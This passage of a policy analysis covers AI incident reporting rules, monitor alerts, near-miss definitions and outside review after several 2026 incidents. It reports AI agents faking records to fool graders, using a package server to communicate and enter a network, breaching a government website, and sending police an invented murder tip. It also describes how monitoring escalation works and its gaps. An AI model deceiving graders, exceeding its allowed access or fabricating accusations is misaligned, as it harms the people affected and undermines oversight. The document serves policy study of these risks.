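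California's SB 53 might have been broader without amendments that, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm. State officials later said that the Hugging Face incident did not meet the reporting threshold, as GovAI notes. Only the clause on deception could plausibly have applied, since some agents had tried to fool their graders with faked records. That clause makes an exception for tests designed to provoke deception, but someone could argue that the exception did not apply because these tests were designed to measure hacking. Even then, the deception would have had to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the law does not say how to measure that.

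*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, SB 53, called the gap a mistake. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state to strengthen it after the incident, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours in 2027 without making the definition of a reportable incident much broader. Fischer and Presta found that no escape by AI agents had clearly met that definition.

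The White House measure of October 2026 followed two disclosures by Anthropic. One of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a live State Department website, and another had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about a murder. A task force called the Super Intelligence Force responded with a statement that requires companies to "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and calls this "not optional". The statement, printed in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), doesn't define an incident, cite a law or name a penalty. The task force held its first formal meeting six days later and discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The measure therefore looks more like a political demand than a legal duty, though a company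 that depends on government contracts might treat the two the same.

The clearest official treatment of near misses is in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI.) The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, even if no outsider is affected. They define a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, which is a lower threshold than usual.

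By this definition, the activity behind the 27 June alert at OpenAI was already a control incident, because agents had used a package server as a message board and a route into the network. If they had tried this and failed, it could have been a near miss. The guidance excludes actions caused by an attacker, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. It also asks companies to score the severity of both kinds of event, but lists severity scores as an area for future work. Hoefer describes channels through which companies can share near misses with the three agencies.

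The main documented change in Canada after Tumbler Ridge was to OpenAI's own rules. Canada appears not to have passed a law by December 2026 that would require an AI company to report a flag like the one in June 2025. Its private-sector privacy law already allowed a company to disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatened someone's life, health or security, but did not require it to.

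### What a better reporting duty might cover

GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Including those incidents matters a great deal because the OpenAI warnings all came from such work. But requiring reports of every ignored warning would be a mistake, because the regulator would mostly receive false alarms.

A more useful reporting duty might have two parts. Companies would report each event in which an agent got past a barrier, such as a network block, whether or not anyone was harmed. They would report other events as quarterly totals, along with exposure, thresholds and the result of a random review. Compulsory reports from nuclear plants work somewhat like the first part.

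It also matters when the deadline starts. Anthropic's model sent the false murder tip in July, but the company did not notice until late September and told the police in early October. California's 15-day deadline starts at discovery, so a company could fail to notice an event for two months and still report on time. This also gives companies a small reason not to look. Starting the deadline at the event itself would be unfair, because companies cannot report what they do not know, but regulators could require them to publish how long they took to discover each event. That would show which companies were slow to detect problems.

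Early reports have a drawback of their own, because first accounts are often wrong. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics website, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI apologised and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation. A short first notice with the uncertain facts marked would have been enough.

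### What companies changed

Since the July incident, the most severe alerts from OpenAI's reasoning monitors page responders at any hour. Teams then have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false or pause the activity. OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes for the notification, so an agent could keep running for up to an hour after a severe flag even if everyone meets these goals. OpenAI is building a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page.

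Requiring proof that an alert is false is a good response to the bias in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, because a harmless earlier alert doesn't prove that the current one is false. But staff can avoid the rule by rating an alert just below the most severe level, so the company should track how ratings change over time. OpenAI also describes the rule as part of its reasoning monitoring, so it may not cover alerts like the one on 27 June, which came from a network security tool. In August, OpenAI was still developing a broader escalation protocol that would cover security signals too. It is unclear whether that protocol will have the same 30-minute limit.

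Anthropic has built software that detects and blocks actions like the false tip. In Anthropic's tests, the software blocked every case the company had described, according to Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026). This is encouraging but weak evidence, since Anthropic designed the software after seeing those cases. The company also extended its transcript reviews, which had focused on cybersecurity tests, to other tasks with internet access.

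By 26 February 2026, about two weeks after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI had changed its criteria for notifying the police, as *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026) reports. According to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which OpenAI published in April, the company notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Reviewers may now find such a risk even if the user never mentions a target, a method and a time. The criteria still require the risk to be "imminent", so much depends on how loosely reviewers interpret that word.

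### The costs of acting on more flags

Whether to act on a flag depends on the cost of the action as well as on the danger. Acting is worthwhile if:

chance the flag is right × chance of an accident if it is × chance the action works × cost of the accident > cost of the action

Suppose pausing an agent costs $20,000 in lost work, an accident would cost $10 million, and a pause prevents it half the time. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance that a flag is right, multiplied by the chance of an accident when it is right, exceeds 0.4 percent. For a routine flag that is right 0.9 percent of the time, with a 1 percent chance of an accident when it is right, the product is 0.009 percent, so pausing for all such flags would waste a lot of money. For a severe flag that is right half the time, with a 10 percent chance of an accident when it is right, the product is 5 percent, which easily justifies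 a pause. These numbers are invented, but both products are so far from 0.4 percent that moderate errors would not change either decision.

Stopped work is usually the easiest drawback to accept, because the company can restart the agent. It is more serious if agents run a hospital's systems or if a pause leaves a task half finished. Frequent pauses would also tempt researchers to move their work to places with fewer monitors. A company could reduce the disruption by first cutting off an agent's network access, then stopping it completely only if the flag proves correct.

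Reviewing private conversations affects many people who have done nothing wrong. At OpenAI, trained staff assess flagged conversations in context and have limited access to users' information. Flagging more conversations would still mean more strangers reading about someone's illness or divorce. In response, some users would stop writing about violent or suicidal thoughts, or move to a model that nobody monitors, and the company would then lose their warning signs.

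A false accusation is the hardest harm to undo. A police visit can frighten a family or end in violence, and a record of it may follow an innocent person for years. The fake tip to Philadelphia police is a caution against automating referrals, because an AI system invented a plausible accusation. The police website treated the tip as spam and nobody investigated it, but a referral from a large AI company that named a real user would presumably get more attention.

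Less drastic actions can be justified with less certainty. In rare cases OpenAI notifies the parents of a teenager who seems to be in acute distress, sharing only what the parents need to know. In April it also announced plans to let adults name a trusted contact who could be notified. Neither step would help if the parent or contact were the source of the danger, and a potential attacker has little reason to name anyone. For self-harm, though, these steps fill much of the gap between showing a helpline number and calling the police.

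### Outside review

A company that judges its own ignored warnings has reason to be lenient, so the federal guidance recommends independent auditors. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that critics complain OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few little-known organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't hire established security firms. OpenAI also had one such firm, CrowdStrike, check its findings on the July incident. Security firms know more about break-ins, but the July case also required people who could interpret agents' reasoning, and few firms have much experience of that.

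Reviewers' access to information probably matters more than their fame. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. But METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

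METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a strong argument for outside review, since people who read only the public report would have been too optimistic. But outside review of this kind has limits, because the public cannot examine those examples and METR saw them only because Anthropic agreed to share them. GovAI would make independent investigations compulsory for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, so that access would no longer depend on the company's agreement.

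Reviewers also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni were lead authors on the 2025 paper that recommended monitoring models' reasoning. The Associated Press gives both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

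The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. OpenAI has legitimate reasons to control such material, which in a case like the July incident can include stolen passwords and other companies' data. The researchers' fear could prove correct even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because employees who are unsure what they're allowed to share may tell reviewers less.

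California's whistleblower rules would give limited help in a dispute of this kind. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report certain dangers to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company. It does not include private evaluators such as METR among these recipients. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Companies could remove much of the uncertainty by agreeing in writing, before a review starts, what staff may show the reviewers and whom to ask about anything else. An independent body like CIRAS could take concerns that staff would rather not raise under their own names.
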